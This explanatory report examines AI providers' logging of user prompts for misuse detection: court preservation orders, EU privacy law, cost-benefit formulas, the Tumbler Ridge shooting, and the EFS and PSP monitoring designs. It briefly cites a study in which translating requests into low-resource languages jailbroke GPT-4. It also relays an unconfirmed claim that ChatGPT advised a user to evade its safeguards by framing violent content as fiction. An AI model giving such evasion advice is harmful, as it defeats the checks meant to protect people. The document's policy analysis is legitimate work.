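The duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, after 136 days. OpenAI said it would still hold some data from April to September in a separate store, open only to a small legal and security team, because the Times continued to demand it. The data probably starts in April because some chats were already waiting for deletion when the order arrived. OpenAI was no longer required to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

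A court order can therefore override a provider's 30-day limit. Under the same order, the invented provider's blanket log would grow from 30 days of traffic (3 billion requests) to 166 days (16.6 billion) by the time the order ended. A selective log would grow from 3 million requests to 16.6 million.

### From 1.4 billion chats to 108 million

The publishers also wanted to search the preserved chats. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times initially demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) described the 20 million as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and API customers.

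OpenAI then objected to handing over the full sample and offered to search it for conversations involving the publishers. Wang rejected that proposal in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that he rejected the argument that the order would invade users' privacy. Wang and the Times had pointed out that Anthropic was willing to produce five million conversations in another case.

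Removing the identifying details proved difficult. The version OpenAI produced in December contained 19 billion redactions, more than 1,000 per conversation, and Wang called the data unusable. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. Any provider that strips names from a misuse log faces the same problem, because the details that identify a person are often needed to understand the conversation.

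In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her instruction that the two sides agree on how to de-identify them. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that these chats predate a filter OpenAI added to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

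That makes 108 million conversations in total. PPC Land reported that the experts' opening reports identified 68 alleged cases of copying in them. OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the sample of 20 million, or about one in 830,000 conversations. Nearly all the people whose chats the lawyers obtained therefore had nothing to do with the dispute, although the published accounts don't report that anyone was identified.

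The publishers say the sample is unreliable. In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued and kept deleting some after the May 2025 order. They also allege that OpenAI could search its logs all along and had done so for its own purposes. They ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quoted their charge that the company "chose obstruction". These are one side's claims, but they show that deleting logs also carries legal risks once a company has been sued.

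On September 4, while the sanctions motion was still undecided, both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on November 2 that Stein had not yet ruled on summary judgment.

### Warrants and logs held by customers

Police can also ask for stored chats. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known US warrant requiring OpenAI to provide information about a user on the basis of prompts. A suspect in a child-abuse investigation had told an undercover agent about his ChatGPT prompts, including a question about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. No misuse classifier should flag that question, so a selective log would probably omit it, while a blanket log would keep it for 30 days along with everyone else's harmless questions.

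Forrester noted that Anthropic's 30-day window matches a period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and warned that safety monitoring and government visibility were now "adjacent concepts". The matching numbers are weak evidence of a connection, because the order covers access to models before release, not customers' conversations.

Moving the log to the customer's servers may not settle who can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that neither company has addressed whether a court could reach such logs in a suit against the AI company. In the Times case, OpenAI said that it did not have possession, custody or control of ChatGPT Enterprise logs. Whether a similar argument would succeed for customer-held logs might depend on how much control the AI company has over them through its scanning software, and the customer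 could still receive a demand directly.

### What did the EU's top court decide?

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled several times on whether governments may order companies to keep everyone's communications records. The first case concerned a 2006 EU directive that made telecom companies store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The companies did not have to store what people said.

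In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck the directive down. It accepted that the records could help fight serious crime. But taken together, they could reveal people's habits, movements and relationships, and the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to any crime. The directive also made no exception for professional secrecy, set no adequate limits on official access, and did not adjust the storage period to how useful the data were. The judges thought that storing the data without people's knowledge was likely to make them feel constantly watched.

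The next day the phone company Tele2 told the Swedish regulator that it would stop storing the data. Swedish law still required storage, and the dispute went to the same court. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the judges held that a country may not require "general and indiscriminate" retention, even to fight serious crime. A country may order targeted retention if objective evidence connects the chosen people or places with serious crime and if it limits the data and the storage period to what is strictly necessary. A court or independent body should normally approve access to the data in advance.

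*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) kept this distinction but set out exceptions. The last column compares them loosely with what an AI provider might do.

| What a government may order companies to keep | When | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | During a serious, genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable, for a limited but renewable period | Blanket logging |
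| Data on particular groups or places | To fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security | Fuller logs for higher-risk accounts |
| The internet addresses assigned to users' connections | To fight serious crime, for a limited period | Account records without text |
| Data a company already holds, frozen on request | To investigate serious crime or threats to national security | Preserving one account's log after a tip |

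In a later *La Quadrature du Net* case, decided in 2024, the court allowed general retention of IP addresses for investigating any crime, as long as companies store them so that nobody can combine them with other data to build a detailed picture of someone's life.

Selective logging is not clearly "targeted" in this sense. Targeted retention starts with a reason to suspect particular people or places, while a first-stage classifier is used on everyone's requests to identify whom to suspect. The 2020 ruling also covered French rules that had software scan traffic data for signs of terrorism. The court treated that scanning as general and indiscriminate in itself and allowed it only during a serious threat to national security. Because such software makes mistakes, the court also required a person to recheck each match before the authorities acted against anyone. By analogy, deleting unflagged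 requests reduces the intrusion but does not remove it.

These rulings concern duties that governments impose, so they apply only by analogy to AI companies that choose to keep logs. A customer can usually change AI providers but can't opt out of a national law. But AI logs contain the text of conversations, which the 2006 directive excluded. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the judges gave that exclusion as a reason the directive did not destroy the essence of the right to privacy.

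The comparison would be much closer if a European government required AI companies to log everything, because the 2020 ruling applied the same reasoning to laws that make website hosts keep personal data on all their users.

### What do the GDPR and the AI Act require?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies directly to an AI company that handles Europeans' personal data. Under its data-minimization rule, the company may process only the data necessary for its stated purpose. Under its storage-limitation rule, the company may keep data that identify people only for as long as that purpose requires. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a law lecturer, on how long to keep data: "You don’t retain the data for longer than you need it for."

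The GDPR doesn't set a retention period in days, but a provider that wants to keep a blanket log for 30 days has to be able to explain why seven days, or a random sample, would not be enough. That explanation may differ by purpose. Investigations are a better justification for storing everything than measurement is, because a small random sample can reveal common classifier failures. The provider would still need some evidence that investigations succeed often enough to matter.

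The provider also needs a legal basis. Preventing fraud and protecting networks can count as legitimate interests, but the provider must weigh them against users' rights. A legitimate interest alone is not enough for health information and other specially protected data, which people often type into chatbots. The provider must also tell users how long it will keep their data, or how it decides. The maximum fine for breaking the basic principles is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

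A provider usually processes a business customer's data on the customer's instructions. If the provider insists on keeping requests for its own safety purposes, it may become legally responsible for that decision, and the customer may have to explain the arrangement to its own clients or patients.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires logs for some systems. Its main logging duty covers "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or marking exams. The companies that develop these systems must build them to record events automatically. Both the developers and the organizations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise.

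These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay them. They now start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act requires logs of high-risk systems to contain the events needed to spot risks and monitor how the system works, but they need not be a full record of prompts and answers. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act lists specific contents, including the input data that led to a match. This is close to selective logging. A general-purpose model offered through an API is not automatically high-risk, so the Act's logging rule doesn't oblige its developer to keep every customer's requests.

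### The costs of keeping only flagged requests

A selective log is much smaller than a blanket one, but it concentrates sensitive material. A thief who stole 3 billion ordinary requests would have to search through recipes and spreadsheet formulas to find anything sensitive. With a selective log, the thief would get the conversations about poisons, hacking and weapons already sorted from the rest. The log also labels the people who wrote them as suspects, and in the running example that label is right for only one in 10,500 requests.

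Providers also often keep flagged requests for longer, up to two years at Anthropic. That can make selective logging worse than blanket logging for people whose work resembles misuse. The table compares a provider that keeps only flagged requests, for two years, with one that keeps everything for 30 days and then deletes it all. It uses the false-positive rates from the running example and from the probe that Kramár and colleagues tested.

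| Harmless requests | Share flagged | Average storage per request, selective | Average storage per request, blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic in the running example | 0.1% | 0.7 days | 30 days |
| Ordinary short requests in the probe test | 0.7% | 5 days | 30 days |
| Security questions in the probe test | 6.7% | 49 days | 30 days |

If more than about 4% of a person's harmless requests are wrongly flagged, the person's harmless requests as a whole spend more time in storage under the selective policy than under a blanket log, assuming the blanket log really does delete everything after 30 days. Security teachers could be flagged that often, as could clinicians when a biology classifier is as broad as Fable 5's was at launch. Anthropic combines the two policies for Fable 5, so these users face the drawbacks of both.

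Language may matter too. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The human labels in the training data had the same bias. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven programs meant to recognize AI-written text. On average, the programs wrongly attributed about 61% of essays by non-native speakers to a machine, but made few such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren.

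Neither study tested a misuse classifier, so their rates don't apply to one. The effect can also run in the opposite direction. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong and colleagues (2023) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and the model gave harmful help with 79% of them, compared with under 1% in English. A classifier with the same weakness would flag too few requests from some language groups, so a selective log would miss more of the misuse written in those languages.

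Providers could measure much of this unevenness without keeping unflagged text. Because nearly all requests are harmless, the share of a language's requests that get flagged is almost the same as its false-positive rate, so providers only need to count the requests and flags in each language. If 10% of traffic is in a language with twice the usual false-positive rate, that language will account for about 18% of flags. Differences between professions are harder to measure, because a provider seldom knows which users are doctors, for example.

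### Does monitoring change what people ask?

Most of the evidence comes from studies of government surveillance. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*, Penney (2016) studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance. Views fell by roughly 20–30%, depending on the method. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker found a drop in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government.

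Reading about terrorism is legal, and many of the people who stopped doing so were probably curious or doing research. But both studies compare behavior before and after a single major news story, and users had reason to fear the police. A company's 30-day log, read mostly by software, may worry people much less.

How freely people talk to an AI could depend on who reads the log. In *It's only a computer*, Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk about themselves to a character on a screen. Those who thought a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things than those who thought a human did. This suggests that a small chance of human review could inhibit people more than automatic scanning does, though the experiment didn't involve stored chats or the threat of a ban.

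Businesses have reacted more visibly. Many declined to use Fable 5 because of its storage rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. This doesn't show whether people who keep using a logged model ask different questions. A provider could test that by telling randomly chosen users about different retention periods, all of them true, and counting how many ask about subjects such as depression, abortion or debt. It should also count requests for malware, since logging will discourage some of the people it was meant to catch.

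## When is keeping everything worth its cost?

A provider pays for a blanket log every year, but the log might prevent a catastrophe only once in several centuries. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, judged US spending against terrorism with a short formula that also suits this problem. Adapted to logging, it gives the extra benefit of a blanket log over a selective one:

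yearly benefit = M × d × a × L

Blanket logging is worthwhile if M × d × a × L exceeds K, its extra yearly cost over selective logging, which includes storage, analysis, privacy risk and lost business. M is the number of catastrophic misuse campaigns that the first-stage classifier misses each year, and d is the chance that later analysis finds such a campaign while its requests are still on file. The share of the harm that someone can still prevent at that point is a, and L is the loss from such a campaign if nobody intervenes.

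In a hypothetical example, the classifier misses one catastrophic campaign a century (M = 0.01), later analysis has a 30% chance of finding it, and half the harm can still be prevented at that point. The product of these three numbers is 0.0015, so if K is $100 million, the log breaks even when L is $100 million / 0.0015, or about $67 billion.

Because the factors are multiplied together, errors in them compound. If M, d and a are all double their assumed values, the break-even loss falls to about $8 billion, and if they are all half, it rises to about $530 billion. M is the hardest to estimate because it counts the campaigns that the classifier missed.

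The formula leaves out everyday uses of a full log, such as finding fraud rings and improving classifiers. If those uses are worth $20 million a year, the log's benefit in catastrophes has to cover only the other $80 million, and the break-even loss falls to about $53 billion.

A provider that considers only its own losses will store too little, because nearly all of L would fall on people outside the company. But it will store too much if it ignores its users, who bear much of the privacy risk.

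### Comparing a full log with a lower threshold

The $67 billion figure comes from comparing a blanket log with an unchanged selective one. A provider could instead lower the threshold for storing requests, which in the running example recovered four fifths of the missed requests. Suppose this costs $10 million a year and recovers 80% of the missed campaigns. Moving from there to a blanket log would cost another $90 million and recover only the remaining 20%.

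| Step | Extra cost per year | Share of missed campaigns recovered | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | $10 million | 80% | $8 billion |
| Then store everything | $90 million | 20% | $300 billion |
| Lower the threshold, when attackers evade the classifier | $10 million | 20% | $33 billion |
| Then store everything | $90 million | 80% | $75 billion |

The value of a blanket log therefore depends heavily on how the missed campaigns got past the classifier. If their requests scored just below the threshold, storing everything is poor value compared with lowering the threshold. If the attackers worked to get very low scores, lowering the threshold recovers little, and storing everything looks about as good as it did in the first comparison.

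The last two rows are more realistic because people planning a catastrophe have good reason to try to evade detection. But evasion probably also reduces d, because the classifier used in offline analysis may miss the same requests. If it cuts d from 0.3 to 0.1, the break-even losses in those two rows triple to $100 billion and $225 billion.

Mueller and Stewart point out that the most cost-effective security measures usually come first. They cite a study of shopping centers in which reporting suspicious packages, the least costly measure, reduced risk by 60%. Searching bags at the entrances, which was expensive and inconvenient, reduced risk by 15%.

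### Is disk space the main expense?

The invented provider's 30-day log holds 3 billion requests. If they were short chats of 10 KB each, the log would take up 30 TB. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage at about 2 cents per gigabyte a month, so storing the log would cost about $600 a month. If every request were instead an agent session of 1 MB, the log would take up 3,000 TB and cost about $60,000 a month.

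Careless engineering can cost more than the storage itself. Google Cloud charges half a cent per 1,000 write operations, so saving 3 billion chats as separate files would cost $15,000 a month, 25 times as much as storing them. Bundling 1,000 chats into each file would reduce the charge to $15. Some of the cheaper storage classes in Amazon S3 bill any file smaller than 128 KB as if it were 128 KB, so a 10 KB chat saved on its own would be billed at about 13 times its actual size.

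Agents create another kind of waste because their software often resends the whole session at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 10 KB, the finished session is 1 MB, but logging all 100 requests takes about 50 MB unless the provider removes the repeats.

Archive storage doesn't help much with a log kept for 30 days. Google Cloud charges only about 0.12 cents per gigabyte a month for it, but bills for at least a year. The minimum charge is therefore about 1.4 cents per gigabyte, a saving of roughly a quarter, and reading the gigabyte once costs another 5 cents.

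Disk prices could also rise. 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage* reports that the Internet Archive and other archivists are struggling to find drives or are paying extremely high prices for them. But even if storage prices tripled, the log of short chats would cost only about $22,000 a year.

Reading the log costs far more than storing it. A gigabyte of English text is roughly 250 million tokens. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, having a small model read the gigabyte once costs $25, while storing it for a month costs 2 cents.

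| | Short chats (10 KB) | Agent sessions (1 MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the 30-day log | 30 TB | 3,000 TB |
| Storage per year | $7,200 | $720,000 |
| Having a small model read every request once, per year | $9 million | $900 million |

A provider whose traffic is mostly long agent sessions would spend nine times the example's K on reading alone. It would need a much cheaper first pass, such as the probes described earlier, or would have to leave most of the log unread until someone had a reason to search it.

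An index of embeddings makes such searches affordable. In an AWS example, an index of 500 million embeddings searched 10 million times a month costs about $1,320 a month. At the same unit prices, storing an index of 3 billion requests and replacing it every month would cost about $4,600 a month, excluding searches and the computing needed to make the embeddings.

Human review can cost even more. If people spent ten minutes on each of the second classifier's 100,000 extra flags a day, at $60 an hour, this would cost $365 million a year. Reviewing only the most suspicious 1% would cost about $3.7 million.

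For short chats, storage, one pass by a small model, and that limited review cost about $13 million a year. Privacy risk and lost business have to make up the other $87 million of K. Lost business could plausibly be that large. A provider with $10 billion in sales and a 30% profit margin would lose $75 million in profit if 2.5% of its sales went to competitors that store less.

The $75 million part of K would mostly disappear if every provider followed the same rule, because customers would have nowhere else to go. Without it, K falls to $25 million and the break-even loss falls to about $17 billion. Much of the $75 million is also not a cost to society, because a competitor would have earned money from the same customers.

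### How large could the loss be?

Mueller and Stewart's estimates of the loss from a terrorist attack range from $100 million to $5 trillion. The 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, Texas, in which 13 people died, is at the low end. They estimate that the attacks of September 11, 2001, caused $200 billion in losses, mostly from lost economic activity rather than deaths and damage. The highest figures are for hypothetical nuclear bombings.

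A pandemic could be worse. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at about $16 trillion in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020).

The table keeps K at $100 million, d at 0.3 and a at 0.5, and shows how often the classifier would have to miss a campaign of each size for the log to break even.

| Size of loss | Estimated loss | Missed campaigns needed to break even |
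|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting | $100 million | About 7 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing | $500 million | 4 every 3 years |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 1 every 7.5 years |
| September 11 attacks | $200 billion | 1 every 300 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 1 every 1,500 years |
| Covid-19, US losses only | $16 trillion | 1 every 24,000 years |

These events show only how large the harm can be. An AI provider's log would not have prevented Covid-19, and a person who tried to cause a pandemic with AI help might not make anyone ill.

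The probability of each outcome of an attempt therefore matters as much as the size of the worst case. Suppose a biological attack has a 90% chance of causing $100 million in losses, a 9% chance of causing $10 billion and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion. The average loss is about $101 billion, well above the $67 billion needed to break even, and nearly all of it comes from the $10 trillion outcome. Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether the chance of that outcome is 1% or 0.5%. At 0.5%, the average loss falls to about $51 billion and the log no longer pays for itself.

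### Weeks for a pathogen, hours for a break-in

A blanket log suits biological misuse better than most cyber misuse because biological misuse is slower, which gives investigators more time. Someone who wants to make a pathogen has to obtain materials, grow the organism and test it, and will probably return to the model with questions for weeks or months. If offline analysis finds the conversations in the third week, the police may be able to prevent all of the harm.

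A thief can use a password script on the evening the model writes it. If the harm comes six hours after the request, a provider that analyzes its log once a day will catch only about a quarter of these requests in time, those made in the six hours before the analysis. Hourly analysis would catch nearly all of them in time, if the classifier recognized them and staff were ready to act. In the pathogen case, hourly analysis would have almost no advantage over daily analysis, but keeping the log longer might preserve the early requests that show what the person was trying to do.

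Large cyberattacks can take longer to prepare than to carry out. The NotPetya attack of June 2017 crippled companies around the world within hours and, according to a White House assessment, caused more than $10 billion in damage. Russian military hackers spread it through Ukrainian accounting software, and they had been planting back doors in the software's updates since April. If they had used an AI model for that work, a log kept for 30 days could have held a record of some of it before the damage began.

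These invented figures treat the two kinds of misuse separately, with K still at $100 million.

| | Biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic campaigns missed (M) | 1 every 500 years | 1 every 5 years |
| Chance that later analysis finds one (d) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share of harm still preventable (a) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Break-even loss, if this were the log's only benefit | $208 billion | $17 billion |

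The $17 billion is more than NotPetya cost, so preventing cyber misuse probably wouldn't justify this log on its own. But the same log covers both kinds of misuse, so the benefits add up. If the biological campaign would cause $1 trillion in losses and the cyber campaign $10 billion, the log is worth $480 million a year for biology and $60 million for cyber. If faster analysis raised the preventable share of cyber harm from 0.1 to 0.4, the cyber benefit would grow to $240 million without the provider storing anything more.

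### Can a tiny probability justify any surveillance?

If L can be large enough, the formula seems to justify almost anything. Mueller and Stewart cite $6–7 million as a common value for one life. At $7 million each, 8 billion lives come to $56 quadrillion. With d and a as before, a $100 million log would then break even if the classifier missed one extinction-level campaign every 84 million years. A $100 billion program of cameras in every home would need only one such campaign every 84,000 years to break even, and nobody can show that the true rates are lower than these.

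Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. The man thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger can always raise the reward enough to outweigh his doubt.

One reply is to use the formula only to work out what someone would have to believe to justify the cost, and then ask whether that belief is plausible. Mueller and Stewart did this for the $75 billion a year that the US had added to its domestic counterterrorism spending. Even if the money halved the risk, the spending would break even only if the country would otherwise face about 300 attacks a year like the Boston bombing, or three every four years like September 11. They considered that implausible. In an earlier paper, they accused officials of focusing on worst cases and of "adding, rather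 than multiplying, the probabilities" (abstract in Schneier, 2011, *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis*).

The US National Security Agency's phone-records programs show why the multiplication matters. Marshall-Genzer (2015) reported Mueller's estimate that the original program, which collected records of most Americans' calls, cost over $100 million a year. A narrower program replaced it in 2015 and cost about $100 million over four years. According to Government Executive's *The Costs of Spying* (2020), the narrower program produced unique information only twice. The threat of terrorism was real, but d was apparently very low.

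Those programs collected no conversations, so a log of AI requests might do better. A statement published by the US privacy oversight board, PCLOB, also conceded that a well-designed program with fewer legal restrictions could succeed. Still, anyone who assumes that d is 0.3 for an AI log should have some evidence for it.

Break-even thinking works less well for extinction. People have some sense of whether 300 bombings a year is plausible, but no experience to help them judge a rate of one campaign in 84 million years.

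Comparing safeguards with each other avoids that difficulty, because L cancels out when two safeguards protect against the same catastrophe. In the first two rows of the threshold table, lowering the threshold costs about $8 billion for each catastrophe it prevents, and then moving to a blanket log costs about $300 billion. Lowering the threshold is 36 times as cost-effective, whether the catastrophe would kill a hundred people or everyone. A provider that fears extinction should therefore spend its next dollar on lowering the threshold, or on a safeguard that is even more cost-effective. But the comparison doesn't show when the provider should stop spending, because if L is large enough, it would eventually buy every safeguard on the list.

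Rights can set a limit on blanket logging. Under the EU court rulings described earlier, a government needs more than a bare possibility of harm to make companies keep everyone's traffic data, however large the imagined loss. But such a rule could forbid a log that would have prevented a pandemic.

Anyone who counts remote catastrophes in favor of logging everything also has to count those the log could cause. A future government might seize a complete record of people's conversations and use it to find and silence its opponents, or a thief might learn how to make a weapon from someone else's stored chats.

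### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter that automated software had detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). The company banned the account for breaking its usage policy but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". According to Mother Jones (2026), staff had debated whether to notify the police before company leaders decided that the case fell short of the threshold.

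A blanket log would have added little for this account, because the classifier flagged it and people read the conversations. The failure was the later decision not to refer the account to the police, as OpenAI has partly conceded. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under its newer, more flexible criteria, and the German broadcaster DW quoted chief executive Sam Altman as "deeply sorry" that it had not done so.

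The reason for that decision is disputed. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported on 30 complaints in which people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended alerting the police and that its global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the safety team. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reported that British Columbia also sued the company later that month for failing to notify the authorities.

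Better monitoring might also have helped with Van Rootselaar's second account. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police, so it still had at least some record of it. OpenAI had not linked the two accounts earlier, and a larger log does not do that by itself.

A classifier could miss conversations that present violent content as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) relates a claim in Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised the shooter to get around its safeguards this way. The magazine did not describe its sources. If the claim is true, a blanket log could have preserved conversations that a selective log lost, but someone would still have had to find them among those of the many users who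 write violent stories.

The case shows that the formula should include another factor, r, the chance that the provider responds properly to what it finds. The first example assumed that r was 1. If r is 0.5, the break-even loss doubles to about $133 billion. Raising r also makes every flag in a selective log more valuable, and it may require only a few more trained staff and a direct contact at the police.

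Reporting users to the police also harms innocent people. If one in 500 people banned for violent content would go on to attack someone, a provider that reported all of them would send the police to 499 people who would not. No one can know whether a call to the Canadian police in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting in February 2026.

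## What have AI companies chosen, and which designs lie in between?

At the start of summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had different logging rules for business customers. By November, both offered schemes in which the customer stores the requests and the provider's software scans them. The schemes seem to differ in how many requests are stored, which affects what the scans can find.

### From June to November 2026

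Before June, eligible business customers could use Claude under zero data retention (ZDR). On June 9, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and only approved partners can use it. Nothing changed for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored.

Anthropic soon loosened its description of who could read the stored requests. In the June version of *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic ruled out employee access unless a conversation was flagged for serious potential harm or the customer asked in writing, and promised that reviewers' tools would prevent copying and downloading. The July version mentions a flag only as an example of what can lead to human review and omits the promise about copying. The practice may not have changed, but customers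 lost two specific assurances. Both versions refer customers to a white paper on the threats to the stored data and the controls against them.

Many regulated businesses did not adopt the models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't do so because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR. The GDPR allows a company to store data for 30 days if it can justify doing so, so this overstates the law. Anthropic's explanation is more convincing. When another company starts holding a business's sensitive data, the business has to notify its own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Anthropic named no customer that had refused. In its August risk report, it still defended the retention requirement, though it expected to lose business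 as a result.

On August 19, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing (PSP). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) noted that some recent frontier models had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, an obvious reference to Anthropic. OpenAI said PSP would let it continue offering zero data retention (ZDR).

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) 13 days later, on September 1. The company had designed the scheme with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security cautioned that these were large buyers who had chosen to take part, so their views may not represent the market. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 under ZDR, and Anthropic later extended this arrangement to Fable 5.2.

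The temporary exemption weakens Anthropic's argument that effective detection requires stored data, because some customers could use its best public models for months without a log. Anthropic limited the risk by restricting the exemption mainly to customers' internal applications, and it can withdraw the exemption after misuse. But the September announcement also says that thieves had stolen enterprise customers' credentials, and vetting customers does not screen out thieves who use those credentials.

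By late November, both systems were in use. In *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, Pogorelec described EFS as a public beta. Anthropic has softened its policy but not dropped it, since 30-day storage is still the default for its most capable models on every platform.

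OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective. OpenAI now refers customers to Appendix A of the technical white paper it promised for September, so that paper has also appeared. PSP doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

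Google and Microsoft host Claude, and Anthropic's 30-day rule applies on their platforms too. Requests stored under the rule on Google Cloud stay within it. On Microsoft Foundry, a customer with ZDR needs a separate Azure subscription to use the models the rule covers, and EFS was not yet available there in late November.

In 2025, Google kept prompts and answers from its Gemini developer API for 55 days to look for misuse, but its enterprise cloud service logged Gemini prompts only after classifiers had found suspicious activity. Microsoft let approved customers of its Azure OpenAI service turn off storage for abuse monitoring.

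### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose an analyst at a bank uses Claude over several days to prepare a break-in at another company, and each request looks like ordinary programming.

1. Real-time classifiers check each request and let it pass.
2. The system transfers the prompt and answer to storage that the bank controls, such as Amazon S3. Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer. The bank can encrypt the data with its own keys, set the access rules and record who opens what.
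3. Monitoring software reads a rolling window of the stored traffic and looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic runs this software on its own platform, while Amazon runs it on Bedrock and Google runs it on the deployments that Google manages.
4. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor answers. The bank can load the case into the system its security team already uses for alerts.
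5. The bank's staff open the original conversations and decide what to do. Employees of Anthropic and the cloud company cannot read them.

Customers can adopt the storage, the keys and the fully automated review separately. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storing, reading, writing and moving the data.

Letting the bank review its own flags helps because Anthropic usually can't tell whether someone who asks about break-ins has permission, but the bank can look up whether it hired the analyst to run a test. Many banks and law firms also restrict who may see privileged or confidential material, and their own reviewers already have clearance.

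Anthropic's announcement does not describe an appeals process. If the bank disciplines the analyst, the analyst has to appeal to the bank. The lack of a described process would matter more if Anthropic restricted the whole bank's access and the bank wanted to contest the decision.

The announcement doesn't give the length of the rolling window either, and The Stack reported that customers would store the data "under their own retention policies". If a customer deletes its log after three days, the monitoring software can only find patterns that appear within three days.

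### How Private Safety Processing works

Convective's description of OpenAI's implementation guide suggests that PSP stores less than EFS. The same analyst's requests would go through these steps:

1. Existing classifiers evaluate each interaction by itself.
2. If a classifier refers the interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule picks it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the bank's own Amazon or Azure storage.
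3. The record expires after 30 days, and the bank may not set it to expire sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but not a copy. If the bank has turned on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.
4. Software examines related interactions together.
5. If the software identifies a risk, the bank receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.
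6. The bank investigates with its own records. To appeal or explain what happened, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

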